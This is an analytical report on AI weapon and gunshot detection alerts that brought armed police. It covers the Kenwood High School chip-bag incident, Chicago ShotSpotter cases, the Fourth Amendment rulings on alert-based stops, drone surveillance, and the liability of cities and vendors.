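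Most of these experiments study people who are free to reject the advice, so they provide little evidence about mandatory dispatch. A vendor's reviewer might be more careful knowing that each published alert sends armed officers, or less careful, assuming the officers will check whether there was a shooting. A city could test this by letting dispatchers decline gunshot alerts on randomly chosen shifts. It would have to follow up the declined alerts, perhaps with a drone or a later search for shell casings, to learn how many were real shootings and in which neighborhoods.

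## Incidents in which an alert brought armed police

On October 20, 2025, an alert from a weapon-detection camera brought armed police to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, where they handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating chips. The county's public schools already let staff decline such alerts, and staff had correctly declined this one within two minutes.

### Kenwood High School

The cameras ran Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert. Omnilert's staff review any alert above a set threshold before passing it on, as Matthews explains in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert and call the police only if they validate it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and Councilman Julian Jones. Principals also receive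 the alerts, but only "for awareness purposes."

Taki Allen was waiting with friends for a ride home from football practice when a camera flagged the object he was holding. The times below come from the joint statement.

| Time | What happened | Who could have stopped the response | What followed for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Software flagged an object, and Omnilert forwarded the alert | Omnilert's reviewer | The company defended the process; students later sued it |
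| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison canceled the alert | They tried to, but the cancellation stayed in the alert system | No public criticism of their decision |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school | The principal, by confirming that the alert was still active | Retraining for administrators |
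| 7:17–7:23 | The school officer called the local precinct, which sent police | The school officer or the precinct, by checking the alert's status | A reminder to school officers about after-hours procedures |
| From 7:23 | Police arrived, drew their guns, and handcuffed and searched Allen | The officers, by taking time to look first | The department defended them; students later sued |

Early reports described one detained student, but the later lawsuit alleges that officers handcuffed and searched four students. Allen told a local television station that he had wondered whether he was about to die (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*).

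The principal, Kate Smith, didn't know about the cancellation. She had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation text. Smith told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds, The Baltimore Banner reported.

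The police department had more reason than the principal to know that the alert had been canceled. One of the three people who canceled it was the department's liaison to the schools, and ten of the fifteen people who received the original alert worked for the department. But officers came because the principal called the school officer, who called the precinct. Apparently nobody involved in those calls asked any of the people who had canceled the alert whether it was still active.

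This route would also have been little use if Allen had been holding a gun, because the first officer would have arrived 19 minutes after the alert.

### How a doubtful image became a person with a weapon

According to the students' complaint, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Judging by the inspector general's figures, recipients should have been far more skeptical. Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to police. So of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four needed police.

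These figures cover all scores, and objects scored at 90% may have been guns more often than the rest. But a principal who sees "90%" cannot tell whether they were without knowing the system's record.

The complaint goes too far when it treats more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that some of them involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The inspector general's figure measures only how often police were needed, and an alert that doesn't require police can still merit a safety officer's attention.

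Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, told Griffin (2025) that the company's reviewers had seen "what appeared to be a firearm," and that the image still looks like a gun to most people. Allen, who also saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert won't release it, citing its privacy policy, so the public can't judge. However, three people at the district and the police department decided within two minutes that there was no gun. Omnilert had sent them a short video along with the still image, so its own reviewers presumably had the same evidence.

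The reviewers may have forwarded the alert more quickly because they expected the district to make the final decision. Omnilert's staff rejected 96% of the flagged objects, yet almost none of the rest needed police, which is consistent with this explanation.

The inspector general attributed the alert mainly to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something near his hip, rather than to the bag. This makes the error harder to fix than it appeared from headlines about chips. Omnilert could train its software to recognize a Doritos bag, but students holding phones, keys or water bottles at their hips could still trigger alerts.

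The uncertainty disappeared as people passed the alert along. Smith told parents that someone on campus "may have" had a weapon, but the officers who arrived were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon." Because the call came from the school's own police officer, it also sounded like a witness report, although nobody at Kenwood had seen a gun except in an image from the camera. Given what Taylor found about dispatch priming, a message like that could have led to Allen's death.

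### Everyone's part worked

Omnilert said it regretted the incident but that "the process functioned as intended," because its software had found a possible threat and people had quickly checked it. The school district also said the technology had worked as intended. The police said their officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time."

Each of these statements is at least arguable about the part of the process its author controlled. Omnilert didn't call the police, the district's safety office canceled the alert, and the officers had heard that someone was armed. But none of the statements covers the whole process. If every part worked as intended and police still handcuffed a boy over a snack, the people who designed the process should explain why. In Baltimore County, those people work for the district and the police department,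 which decided who would receive alerts and how a cancellation would reach them.

The district changed its account of the principal's role. Two days after the incident, Griffin reported that Smith had "followed protocol" by alerting the school's officer. Six days later, the joint statement promised steps to ensure that staff "fully understand and follow established protocols," and told administrators to contact the safety office directly if they had concerns. Both accounts may be right if the district had one rule for reports of a weapon and another for camera alerts. A principal looking at a picture of what seemed to be a gun could easily have followed the wrong rule.

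It is also unclear how well she had been taught the difference. Officials told the inspector general that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the district provided no attendance logs to confirm this.

County council members demanded reviews. Izzy Patoka wrote that no child should be "accosted by police for eating a bag of Doritos." Jones, a council member and former fire chief who was running for county executive, said that a very bad outcome has "multiple failure points," according to The Baltimore Banner. Within about a week, he was praising both agencies in the joint statement. He wrote that they had shown him cases in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes," but he described none of them. Because he issued his findings jointly with the agencies he was reviewing, his review was a weak check on them.

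Parker and Pryce reported that Councilman Mark Conway proposed oversight hearings in neighboring Baltimore City, where the schools had a $5.5 million contract with Evolv, another weapon-detection company.

The inspector general's more independent report, released in November 2025, found weaknesses in the school procedures that let a canceled alert reach police as an active threat. The district interpreted the report favorably to itself, saying that it "affirms the information" the district had already given the public, but agreed to adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained administrators and its police partners that month.

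Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects that racial bias played a part. The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias," and noted that the software analyzes objects and does not use race. That does not rule out bias, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some people, for instance if it is worse at distinguishing a dark object from a dark hand in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing error rates for people with different skin tones. Davis also wondered whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software could not show.

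The four students sued on November 17, 2026, a year after the incident, according to *Omnilert*, a page by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The students allege unlawful stops and searches by police, inadequate procedures at the schools, and negligence by Omnilert. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have proper procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations. Before the suit, the only consequences the district and police had announced were training and reminders.

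### Getting a cancellation to the police

Getting a cancellation to everyone who might act on an alert is hard because the alert can spread outside the system that produced it. The complaint alleges that Smith sent the school officer a screenshot, which a cancellation would not update.

The inspector general told the district to consider sending alerts to fewer people. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends its alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin. He also said his district had never had a false positive, but he described asking principals to identify flagged students who may have been playing with toy weapons. He probably meant that no mistaken alert had led to a police response. With fewer recipients, however, the people in the building learn later about a real gun.

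The inspector general also recommended that staff train twice a year and use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. These changes would help a principal who reopens the alert before calling, but would do less for a dispatcher, who receives a phone call and never sees the app.

The students' lawyers propose a stronger safeguard, in which cancellations would appear automatically in the police dispatch system and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone. At Kenwood, the cancellation would have reached the precinct 11 minutes before the school officer called. The check would take seconds if each alert had a number, and it wouldn't depend on a principal remembering her training after hours.

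The lawyers would also require the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule could be dangerous if applied too broadly, because reviewers can mistakenly cancel an alert about a real threat, and a teacher who then sees a gun in a student's hand must be able to bring the police at once. A district could avoid this problem by treating anything a person sees directly as a new report and requiring agreement only when the evidence is the same picture the reviewers already rejected.

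### A second alert at Parkville

On Friday, November 7, 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought county police to Parkville High School around 5 p.m. Staff moved students to a safe area while officers searched the property. They found no threat, and normal activities resumed, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025).

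The principal told families that a police supervisor had requested the search "out of an abundance of caution." That supervisor made a decision and can be asked to explain it. The police searched a place instead of pointing guns at a particular student, which was a much better response if the camera had flagged another harmless object. Neither Patch nor WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* mentioned any detentions.

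However, Parkville also shows how little the public learns when an alert ends without incident. Patch didn't report what the camera had flagged or whether the district's staff had validated the alert. If they validated it, they either made a mistake or saw something that justified a search. If they canceled it, the Kenwood failure happened again two days after a staff safety meeting. The evidence doesn't quite establish that the alert was a false alarm, because a person with a gun could have left before the police arrived.

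### Two shootings after Chicago alerts

In January 2024, when Chicago still sent police to every ShotSpotter alert, officers responding to one encountered a boy setting off fireworks. An officer shot at him and missed. The Civilian Office of Police Accountability, the city agency that investigates police shootings, said its preliminary investigation found that nobody used a gun against the officers and that no weapon was recovered.

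Under that rule, only the vendor's reviewer could have kept the officers from being sent, and after that only the officers could have prevented the shooting. The agency investigates police officers, so it could examine the decision to fire, but it could not discipline a private company's reviewer or ask a court to judge the alert threshold.

The agency's findings don't establish that the original alert was false, though fireworks may well have caused it. If they did, a bang heard as officers arrived would seem to confirm the alert, even though both came from the same fireworks. An officer who treated them as separate pieces of evidence would become more certain without having learned anything new.

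The alert that preceded the police killing of 13-year-old Adam Toledo was correct, so better sensors would not have prevented his death. Early on March 29, 2021, ShotSpotter detected gunfire in Chicago's Little Village neighborhood. Prosecutors said a 21-year-old man with Toledo had fired at a passing car. Officers arrived, and one chased Toledo down an alley. Body-camera video shows that Toledo had a gun in his hand less than a second before the officer shot him, but that his hands were empty and rising when the shot hit him. Police found the gun behind a fence beside him.

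The alert justified sending armed officers, and probably made them expect an armed suspect. It could not show whether the officer should have chased a boy into an alley alone, or whether the officer had time to see that the boy's hands were empty. People who examined the same video disagreed about that. Prosecutors announced in March 2022 that they would not charge the officer, while the police accountability office recommended that the city fire him. The police department had no policy on foot chases when the chase happened, and introduced one within months.

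A vendor can fairly say that its gunshot system worked the night Toledo died, so a city that judged the system only by precision would record his death as the result of a correct alert. To learn from the case, the city would also need to record what officers did after they arrived and who approved their tactics.

### What case reports leave out

Kenwood's timeline shows that a cancellation can fail to reach the police even when the police helped to make it. This one well-documented case doesn't show how often cancellations fail, or whether a district with weapon-detection cameras is safer than one without them.

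*States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that no federal agency tracks schools' use of these systems. It also describes successes, such as the arrest of a 17-year-old in Nashville in March 2026 after a detector identified a loaded handgun in his backpack. Nashville's schools also use Omnilert, and a student there is suing the company over a gun that its cameras allegedly missed before a fatal shooting. Collecting more stories of either kind would not show whether the arrest or the missed gun is more typical.

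News reports can undercount the alerts that bring armed police. Suppose a district received 3,000 alerts and two led to news reports about armed police, a rate of one in 1,500. If armed officers also responded to another 18, looked around and left without any news coverage, the true rate would be one in 150. Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. The district could calculate its actual rate by matching those alerts with police dispatch records, if the records identify which calls began with a camera.

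A false alert may never become public if police leave without confronting anyone. If the officers at Kenwood had seen some teenagers with a bag of chips and driven off, the police record might have shown only an unfounded report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The students might never have known, and the school would have had no reason to write to parents. News coverage is therefore skewed toward cases in which police detained someone, fired a gun or visibly disrupted a school. The same is probably true of coverage of police stops after a plate reader's mistake. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, doesn't correct this skew because it relies heavily on the press. Its entry on Parkville is based on a single news report.

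Near misses involve the same failures as incidents in which someone is hurt, so a department could learn from them without anyone being harmed. In Chicago, the accountability office investigated the fireworks case because an officer had fired his gun. If he had recognized the fireworks a second earlier and held his fire, the dispatch office would probably have closed the alert under its catch-all code.

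## What courts have decided about alerts, stops and liability

Courts also see a skewed sample of alerts. In a criminal case, a judge usually examines a police stop only if officers found something, such as a gun, and the defendant asks the judge to keep it out of evidence. If a firecracker triggers an alert and officers stop a man, search him and release him, he has no evidence to exclude. He could sue, but the damages for a ten-minute stop are rarely large enough to interest a lawyer. Judges have therefore written much more about alerts that were probably right than about alerts that were wrong.

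### What a gunshot alert allows officers to do

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To stop someone briefly, police need reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts suggesting that this particular person is involved in a crime. Those facts can fall well short of making guilt more likely than not, but a hunch isn't enough. A gunshot alert gives police a time and a place but no description of a suspect, so courts have had to decide how much an alert counts toward reasonable suspicion of anyone found there.

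The federal appeals court in Chicago first considered whether gunshot-detection alerts could help justify a stop in a case from Peoria, Illinois. At about 4:45 a.m. one day in July 2018, an officer responding to two ShotSpotter alerts, the first about five and a half minutes old, stopped the only car he saw on a short dead-end street. A passenger, Terrill Rickmon, had a bullet wound in his leg and a pistol under his seat, which he could not legally have because of a felony conviction. In *United States v. Rickmon* (Flaum, 2020), the court upheld the stop 2–1, citing the empty road, the hour, the danger of a shooting, the officer's experience with the block and a 911 caller's report of cars leaving. But the majority doubted that a single alert would have been enough by itself.

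Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented. In her view, only its presence on the street set the car apart, and the officer had admitted that he would have stopped any car there. The 911 caller had also mentioned a man running away. Wood pointed out that nobody had suggested Rickmon was the shooter, and that his wound made him look more like a victim. Rickmon received 75 months in prison for having the gun.

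Washington, DC's highest local court ruled against the police in a case with weaker facts. In September 2018, two officers received an alert for a single shot about a block away. They had heard nothing, and nobody called 911. A few minutes later, Maurice Mitchell rode past on a bicycle, dressed in black. He flinched when he saw the patrol car and pedaled faster. The officers followed him, away from the address they had been sent to check, and found a gun in a bag on his handlebar. Another officer went to the address and found people there but no sign of an emergency. The court held in *Mitchell v. United States* (Howard, 2024) that an alert can contribute to reasonable suspicion but can't justify stopping whoever is nearby, because police could then stop almost everybody in the neighborhood.

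The supreme courts of Wisconsin and Pennsylvania upheld stops when officers arrived within a minute of an alert. In Milwaukee, officers saw only Avan Nimmer at the location, and he doubled his pace and dug around at his left side (Bradley, 2022, *State v. Nimmer*). In Pittsburgh, an officer arrived 10 to 15 seconds after a second alert at 2 a.m. He saw Jamar Foster leave a parked car and walk toward a house while his companion moved around inside the car, grabbing at things. *Commonwealth v. Foster* (Dougherty, 2026) found that these facts together amounted to reasonable suspicion.

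| Person stopped | Time since an alert | What else the officers knew | Was the stop lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrill Rickmon, Peoria | About 5½ minutes after the first | 911 report; only car on a dead-end street | Yes, 2–1 |
| Avan Nimmer, Milwaukee | Up to 1 minute | Alone; sped up and reached for his side | Yes |
| Maurice Mitchell, Washington | A few minutes | Flinched and sped up; no 911 calls | No |
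| Jamar Foster, Pittsburgh | 10–15 seconds after the second | Only two people present; he walked away | Yes, 5–2 |

These times start when the police receive the alert, not when someone fires. Donohue, dissenting in *Commonwealth v. Foster* (2026), adds the 30 to 45 seconds the company needs to process a sound, which makes the delay in Foster's case at least 40 to 60 seconds. In that time, a shooter could leave or an innocent couple could park. The officer also testified that alerts are accurate to within 80 to 100 feet, and he couldn't rule out shots on the next block. Donohue's objection has force, but as the majority replied, a minute is still a very quick response, and police can stop people without being certain.

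### The accuracy that nobody disputed

A simple formula shows what the judges were weighing. Let q be the alert's precision, s the chance that the shooter is still in view when officers arrive, and n the number of people they see. If nothing else distinguishes these people, the chance that any one of them is the shooter is roughly

q × s / n.

Suppose half of all alerts are real and half of shooters are still there when police arrive. A lone pedestrian then has a 25% chance of being the shooter, and each person in a group of five has a 5% chance. Courts have paid close attention to how quickly police arrived and whether the street was otherwise empty. They have barely examined the share of alerts that are real, although it matters just as much. If half of shooters are still there, a lone pedestrian's chance of being the shooter is 6.5% when 13% of alerts are real and 47.5% when 95% are, the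 two ends of the range in New York's June 2023 data. When a vendor lowers its trigger threshold, a smaller share of alerts is real, which weakens the justification for every stop based on them.

Defendants have given courts little reason to examine the precision of alerts. Rickmon's lawyer questioned ShotSpotter's reliability but didn't pursue the challenge, and Nimmer's lawyer told the Wisconsin court that he wasn't disputing it. Foster offered no evidence against the alerts at his first hearing. These choices make sense for people whom police found near a gun. Foster testified that he had heard the shots, and his companion told police that her pistol had gone off by accident. People who had no gun and heard no shot have the best reason to challenge an alert's accuracy, but they are seldom defendants.

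Justice Rebecca Dallet agreed that police could stop Nimmer, but in a separate opinion joined by two colleagues, she warned against using alerts as a "dragnet." She cited the Chicago inspector general's finding that over 90% of dispatched alerts led to no documented evidence of a gun crime. Nebraska's supreme court held in 2014 that the technology was reliable, so a defendant who raises the issue now would face an earlier ruling on it.

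Foster's case also bears on Chicago officers' habit of citing the number of past alerts in an area. Prosecutors argued that he was in a high-crime area based on the officer's remark that the block had been a "hot spot" in the past, but the Pennsylvania court rejected this as too vague. Prosecutors could respond with exact counts of recent alerts, which would sound more specific. Unless someone checks how many of those alerts were real, a judge could treat alerts set off by firecrackers as proof of crime.

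### Why an alert resembles an anonymous tip

A court that doubts an alert can compare it with an anonymous tip. In 1995, an anonymous caller told Miami-Dade police that a young Black male in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop had a gun. Officers found a 15-year-old matching the description, searched him, and took a gun from his pocket. In *Florida v. J.L.*, Ginsburg (2000) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the search was unlawful. The tip described the boy correctly, but police had no reason to believe that the caller knew about a hidden gun. Finding the gun didn't make the search lawful, because officers must justify a search by what they knew beforehand. The court also refused to make an exception for tips about firearms.

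A gunshot alert gives evidence of a possible crime but doesn't identify a suspect. Flaum called ShotSpotter "analogous to an anonymous tipster," whose report the 911 calls then confirmed. Pennsylvania's prosecutors argued that an alert deserves more trust than a tip because it involves no person who might lie, but the company's reviewers can make honest mistakes. Dougherty avoided the comparison, calling it an unnecessary complication.

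Weapon-detection cameras fit the comparison better because, like the caller in Miami, they flag a specific person as having a gun. If police in a public park searched someone solely because of an unchecked camera alert, the *J.L.* ruling would give that person a good argument that the search was unlawful. Prosecutors could answer that an image, unlike a stranger's word, is evidence that officers can examine for themselves. The law is even less clear in schools, because Ginsburg expressly left open whether officials there may search on weaker information. The court hearing the Kenwood students' lawsuit may have to address that question.

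Justice Anthony Kennedy's concurrence suggests that courts could ask for evidence of a source's past reliability. He imagined an unnamed caller with a familiar voice who correctly reports crimes on two nights, and thought police might reasonably trust a similar call on the third. He also complained that Florida had supplied no data on the reliability of anonymous tips. A detection system sends far more reports than any caller, so a city could measure the system's track record. A judge who knew that fewer than 1% of the alerts reaching Baltimore County's schools had needed police would surely want more evidence than another alert before approving a search.

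### Whether a drone flight is a search

If an alert sends a drone instead of an officer, police may not need reasonable suspicion, because watching someone isn't always a search. The Supreme Court's main cases on aerial observation involve crewed aircraft. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Court held that police needed no warrant to look into a fenced backyard from a plane at 1,000 feet. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), officers in a helicopter at 400 feet saw marijuana through a gap in a greenhouse roof. According to NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, the reasoning was that looking down was not a search because the helicopter was where aviation rules allowed it to be.

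This reasoning fits small drones poorly. A limit meant to prevent collisions, not to protect privacy, usually keeps police drones within about 200 feet of the ground, where helicopters rarely fly. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote decided *Riley*, thought courts should instead ask whether the public regularly flies at the height police used. As drone deliveries become common, her test could leave people with less privacy even if police practices don't change.

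Whether surveillance counts as a search can also depend on the equipment. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that aiming a heat sensor at a house was a search, partly because the device wasn't in general public use. A drone with a thermal camera could raise the same problem. An ordinary zoom lens is harder to classify, since anyone can buy one.

Courts give people more protection against long-term tracking than against brief observation. Baltimore hired a company to fly planes that photographed most of the city, often for twelve hours a day, so that analysts could follow people and cars to and from serious crimes. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held that police conducted a search when they used the data, because it let them reconstruct the whole of people's movements. The vote was 8–7, according to ABA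 Journal's *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules*.

A single drone flight to a gunshot alert is much more like the helicopter than Baltimore's planes. But a department that kept the video from thousands of flights and let officers search it for a face or a license plate could create something closer to what Baltimore had. No single launch would look excessive, so it is hard to say at what point police would need a warrant. Even if a court called a flight a search, police would probably claim an emergency, as they could under state warrant laws.

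People who think a drone has spied on them also struggle to get a ruling on whether the flights were legal. A Michigan township repeatedly flew a drone over Todd and Heather Maxon's property to gather evidence against them in a civil dispute. According to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan Supreme Court Creates Giant Loophole for Warrantless Surveillance* (2024), a press release from the Maxons' lawyers, the state's supreme court ruled that the township could use the evidence even if the flights were unconstitutional. The court therefore didn't decide whether they were.

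Criminal Legal News' *Modern Drone Surveillance* describes a similar difficulty in Meyer's suit over a county's drone flights. She knew that drones had watched her property but not when, how high or with what cameras. The county had that information, but she could normally demand it only if her case survived an early motion to dismiss, and the court dismissed it. Arturo Castañares needed four years to get 25 videos from Chula Vista, even though he sued under a law meant to give the public access.

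### Officers, cities and qualified immunity

Someone who wants money for an unlawful stop usually sues under Section 1983, a federal law that allows suits against people who violate constitutional rights while using state or local authority. Who might have to pay then depends on two doctrines.

Qualified immunity protects individual officials unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. A court can therefore find that a stop was illegal and still dismiss the claim against the officer. New technology strengthens this defense because, until an appeals court has ruled on a given kind of alert, an officer can argue that nobody had explained how much weight to give it.

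Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but the Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that a city is liable under Section 1983 only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because it employs the officer. Bad training can count as a policy, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent, which usually means that officials knew of a pattern of violations and did nothing. A city that never compares its alerts with its stop reports may not learn of a pattern, and a plaintiff would then have to find it without the city's help.

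The Supreme Court took a similar approach to wrong information in *Herring v. United States* (2009), a case about evidence rather than damages. An Alabama officer arrested Bennie Herring because a neighboring county's computer listed a warrant for him. Officials had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. The clerk discovered the mistake within about 15 minutes, but officers had already found drugs and a pistol. The court voted 5–4 to let prosecutors use them, because suppressing evidence is meant to discourage police misconduct and this was an isolated act of carelessness.

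The majority said the result could be different if the errors were reckless or systemic. That exception could apply to a license plate list that still includes many recovered cars, or to a face watchlist that nobody maintains. To use it, a defendant would need to show how often the list is wrong. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the threat of losing evidence gives police a reason to keep their databases accurate. She was probably right about the incentive, since the people who maintain such a list are seldom harmed by its errors.

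### Denise Green and the unread license plate

In San Francisco in March 2009, a camera on a patrol car misread one digit of the license plate on Denise Green's Lexus sedan. It was dark, the camera's picture was blurry, and the officers in the patrol car did not confirm the plate by eye. They radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who correctly replied that it belonged to a stolen truck.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the exchange and saw Green's car. He assumed the other officers had checked the plate and didn't read all of it himself, even though he stopped behind her at a red light. Several officers then pointed guns at Green, a 47-year-old with knee trouble, and made her kneel in handcuffs before someone eventually read the plate.

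A trial judge dismissed Green's lawsuit, but in 2014 the federal appeals court for the western states revived it. The court held that a jury could find that an unverified match did not give Kim reasonable suspicion, and it denied him qualified immunity. It also let Green's claim against the city go forward. San Francisco later paid her $495,000.

The ruling is useful because the court didn't let each officer rely on a check that nobody had made. Kim had the last chance to compare the plate and didn't. But the ruling works well only for errors that an officer can see, such as a wrong license plate, which takes a few seconds to check. An officer who arrives on a quiet street can't check whether a sound four minutes earlier was a gunshot, so the last person in the chain bears much less responsibility.

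The error in Aurora, Colorado, was even easier to catch. In August 2020, police stopped Brittney Gilliam and four girls aged 6 to 17 after a plate reader match. They drew their guns, made the girls lie face down in a parking lot and handcuffed some of them. The system had read Gilliam's plate correctly, but the stolen vehicle with the same number was a motorcycle from Montana. The city agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million. A bystander's video of the children crying had spread widely, and the city might have paid much less for a similar mistake that wasn't filmed.

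### *Williams v. Chicago*

Michael Williams, who had spent nearly a year in jail on a murder charge, filed the most ambitious American lawsuit over gunshot alerts in July 2022. The amended complaint, the MacArthur Justice Center's *Williams v. City of Chicago* (2022), named the city, its police superintendent and more than 20 officers as defendants, but not SoundThinking.

Williams had given a young neighbor, Safarian Herring, a ride on May 31, 2020. He told police that someone had shot Herring through the car's open window. Detectives decided that Williams had fired from inside the car. According to the complaint, they based this conclusion on a ShotSpotter report, ignored forensic evidence that the shot hadn't come from close range, and failed to look into a dark sedan in the next lane. ShotSpotter's contract with Chicago had warned that the system couldn't be relied on in most cases to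 detect shots inside vehicles.

Two other plaintiffs challenged ordinary stops. Officers responding to an alert in April 2021 found Daniel Ortiz outside a laundromat, where he was finishing his family's laundry. They handcuffed him, searched his car and arrested him over marijuana and a bottle of painkillers that he said he took for a work injury. He spent a night in jail, and the charges were dismissed the next day. Derick Scruggs was working as a licensed armed guard at an auto parts store when officers detained him after an alert. A supervisor ordered his release, but the officers came back the following day and arrested him because his registration had lapsed. He said he lost his livelihood. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and no court ruled on them.

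Ortiz and Scruggs also sued on behalf of everyone whom police had stopped or would stop without adequate grounds because of an alert. They asked the court to bar police from using alerts to justify stops. The suit also claimed that Chicago's placement of the microphones was discriminatory. About 80% of the city's Black residents lived in covered districts, compared with 65% of Latino residents and 30% of white residents. Under the US Constitution, plaintiffs must show that a city intended to discriminate. The Illinois Civil Rights Act can also cover policies with a discriminatory effect, so this claim didn't depend on proving that any particular officer broke the rules. Police could have answered that the microphones were in the districts with the most shootings, but no court ruled on that dispute.

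WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reports that Williams accepted $500,000 from the city in March 2026. The city had made a formal offer of judgment, which lets a defendant end a case before trial by offering a fixed sum. The judgment includes no finding that the city was responsible. Chicago's council must approve settlements above $100,000, but the offer of judgment avoided a vote. The city's procurement officer had also been able to buy ShotSpotter without a council vote, so aldermen could avoid taking a recorded position on either the purchase or the payment.

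Chicago had agreed the previous August to pay $90,000 to two men who said that officers had improperly stopped them because of alerts. WTTW News mentions no limits on future stops in either deal. Such limits would have had little immediate effect because the microphones were already off, but the city has been considering a replacement. The ShotSpotter contract cost over $9 million a year, according to the complaint. Williams's payment equals about three weeks of service at that rate, which is too little to be much of a deterrent.

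SoundThinking (2026) replied that it was not a party to the suit, that its system identifies gunfire, not people, and that police and prosecutors alone decide on arrests and charges. It added that police arrested Williams almost three months after the alert, and that the arrest report did not mention ShotSpotter. The company also took credit for his release, saying it told prosecutors, unprompted, that the system isn't designed to detect shots inside a closed vehicle, which Williams's lawyers had failed to raise. According to the complaint, however, his lawyers challenged the evidence, and prosecutors backed down when they had to defend it.

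SoundThinking is right that it arrested nobody, and the detectives, who had months to investigate, have a weaker excuse than an officer who is told of gunshots and has seconds to react. But police could not have used the report as they did if the company's reviewer had not changed its label from firecracker to gunshot. The contract's warning helped Williams because it showed that the officers should have known better. It would also have helped SoundThinking if he had sued the company, since a seller can more easily blame customers for a use it warned them against.

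SoundThinking emphasizes its role more when its alerts help in court. Its *Court to ShotSpotter Critics* celebrates a June 2025 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York in *Simmons v. Ferrigno*, a lawsuit over a police shooting in Rochester. The judges allowed ShotSpotter recordings that the plaintiff had tried to exclude. According to the company, they found the audio authentic, relevant and helpful to the jury. The ruling meant jurors could hear the audio and decide how much weight to give it, but it didn't establish how often the system's alerts are right.

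### Suing the company

Product liability law makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. A trigger threshold is most naturally treated as part of the design, and a plaintiff challenging a design typically must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. This law may not apply to detection systems, because courts have traditionally reserved it for physical goods and a detection company may say that it sells a service. Some courts, however, have recently allowed product liability claims over apps. A plaintiff can also claim ordinary negligence, which doesn't require a product.

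Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it was likely to prevent. In the earlier choice between settings A and B, a company that stays at B is negligent under this test if a missed shooting is more than 7.6 times as bad as a false dispatch. A council would face the same tradeoff, but a jury decides it after seeing one injured person. In a case about a missed gun, jurors will meet a grieving family but not the households that a lower threshold would have disturbed.

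Omnilert already faces suits from the Kenwood students over a false alert and from the student in Nashville over a missed gun. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Nashville's Antioch High School, killing a 16-year-old girl, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. The school district said the system missed his gun because the cameras did not have a clear enough view of it. The system later reacted to the guns of police who came to help.

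The Nashville plaintiff has a harder case than that detail suggests. The system can't detect a gun that isn't visible on camera, so the fault may lie with whoever decided where to put the cameras. The plaintiff must also show that an alert would have changed the outcome. If the gun was visible only a few seconds before the first shot, the company's reviewer would probably still have been checking the image when the shooting started. The Kenwood students can more easily show that the alert started the events that led to their detention. But Omnilert can argue that district staff canceled the alert and that the decisions that brought the police came afterward.

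Even if both kinds of suit succeeded, vendors would have a stronger financial reason to avoid missed shootings than false alerts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one missed shooting in ten costs a company $2 million in court and one false alert in a thousand costs it $50,000. Its expected cost is $200,000 for each missed shooting and $50 for each false alert, so it would save money by accepting up to 4,000 more false alerts to catch one more shooting. The imbalance is realistic because a death is worth far more in court than a frightening visit from the police. Lawsuits could therefore encourage vendors to set their thresholds low, as New York's contract does. A contract that makes the vendor reimburse the city would change who pays but leave this imbalance in place.

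The SAFETY Act, a federal law from 2002, can limit the larger claims against companies that sell detection systems. Congress wanted companies to develop antiterrorism technology without fear of ruinous lawsuits. If the Department of Homeland Security designates a product under the act, the act limits the seller's liability for a terrorist attack to an amount of insurance that the department sets, and it bars punitive damages. A higher level of approval, certification, can give the seller a nearly complete defense unless the seller misled the department. Weapon-detection companies, including Evolv and ZeroEyes, advertise that they have the designation.

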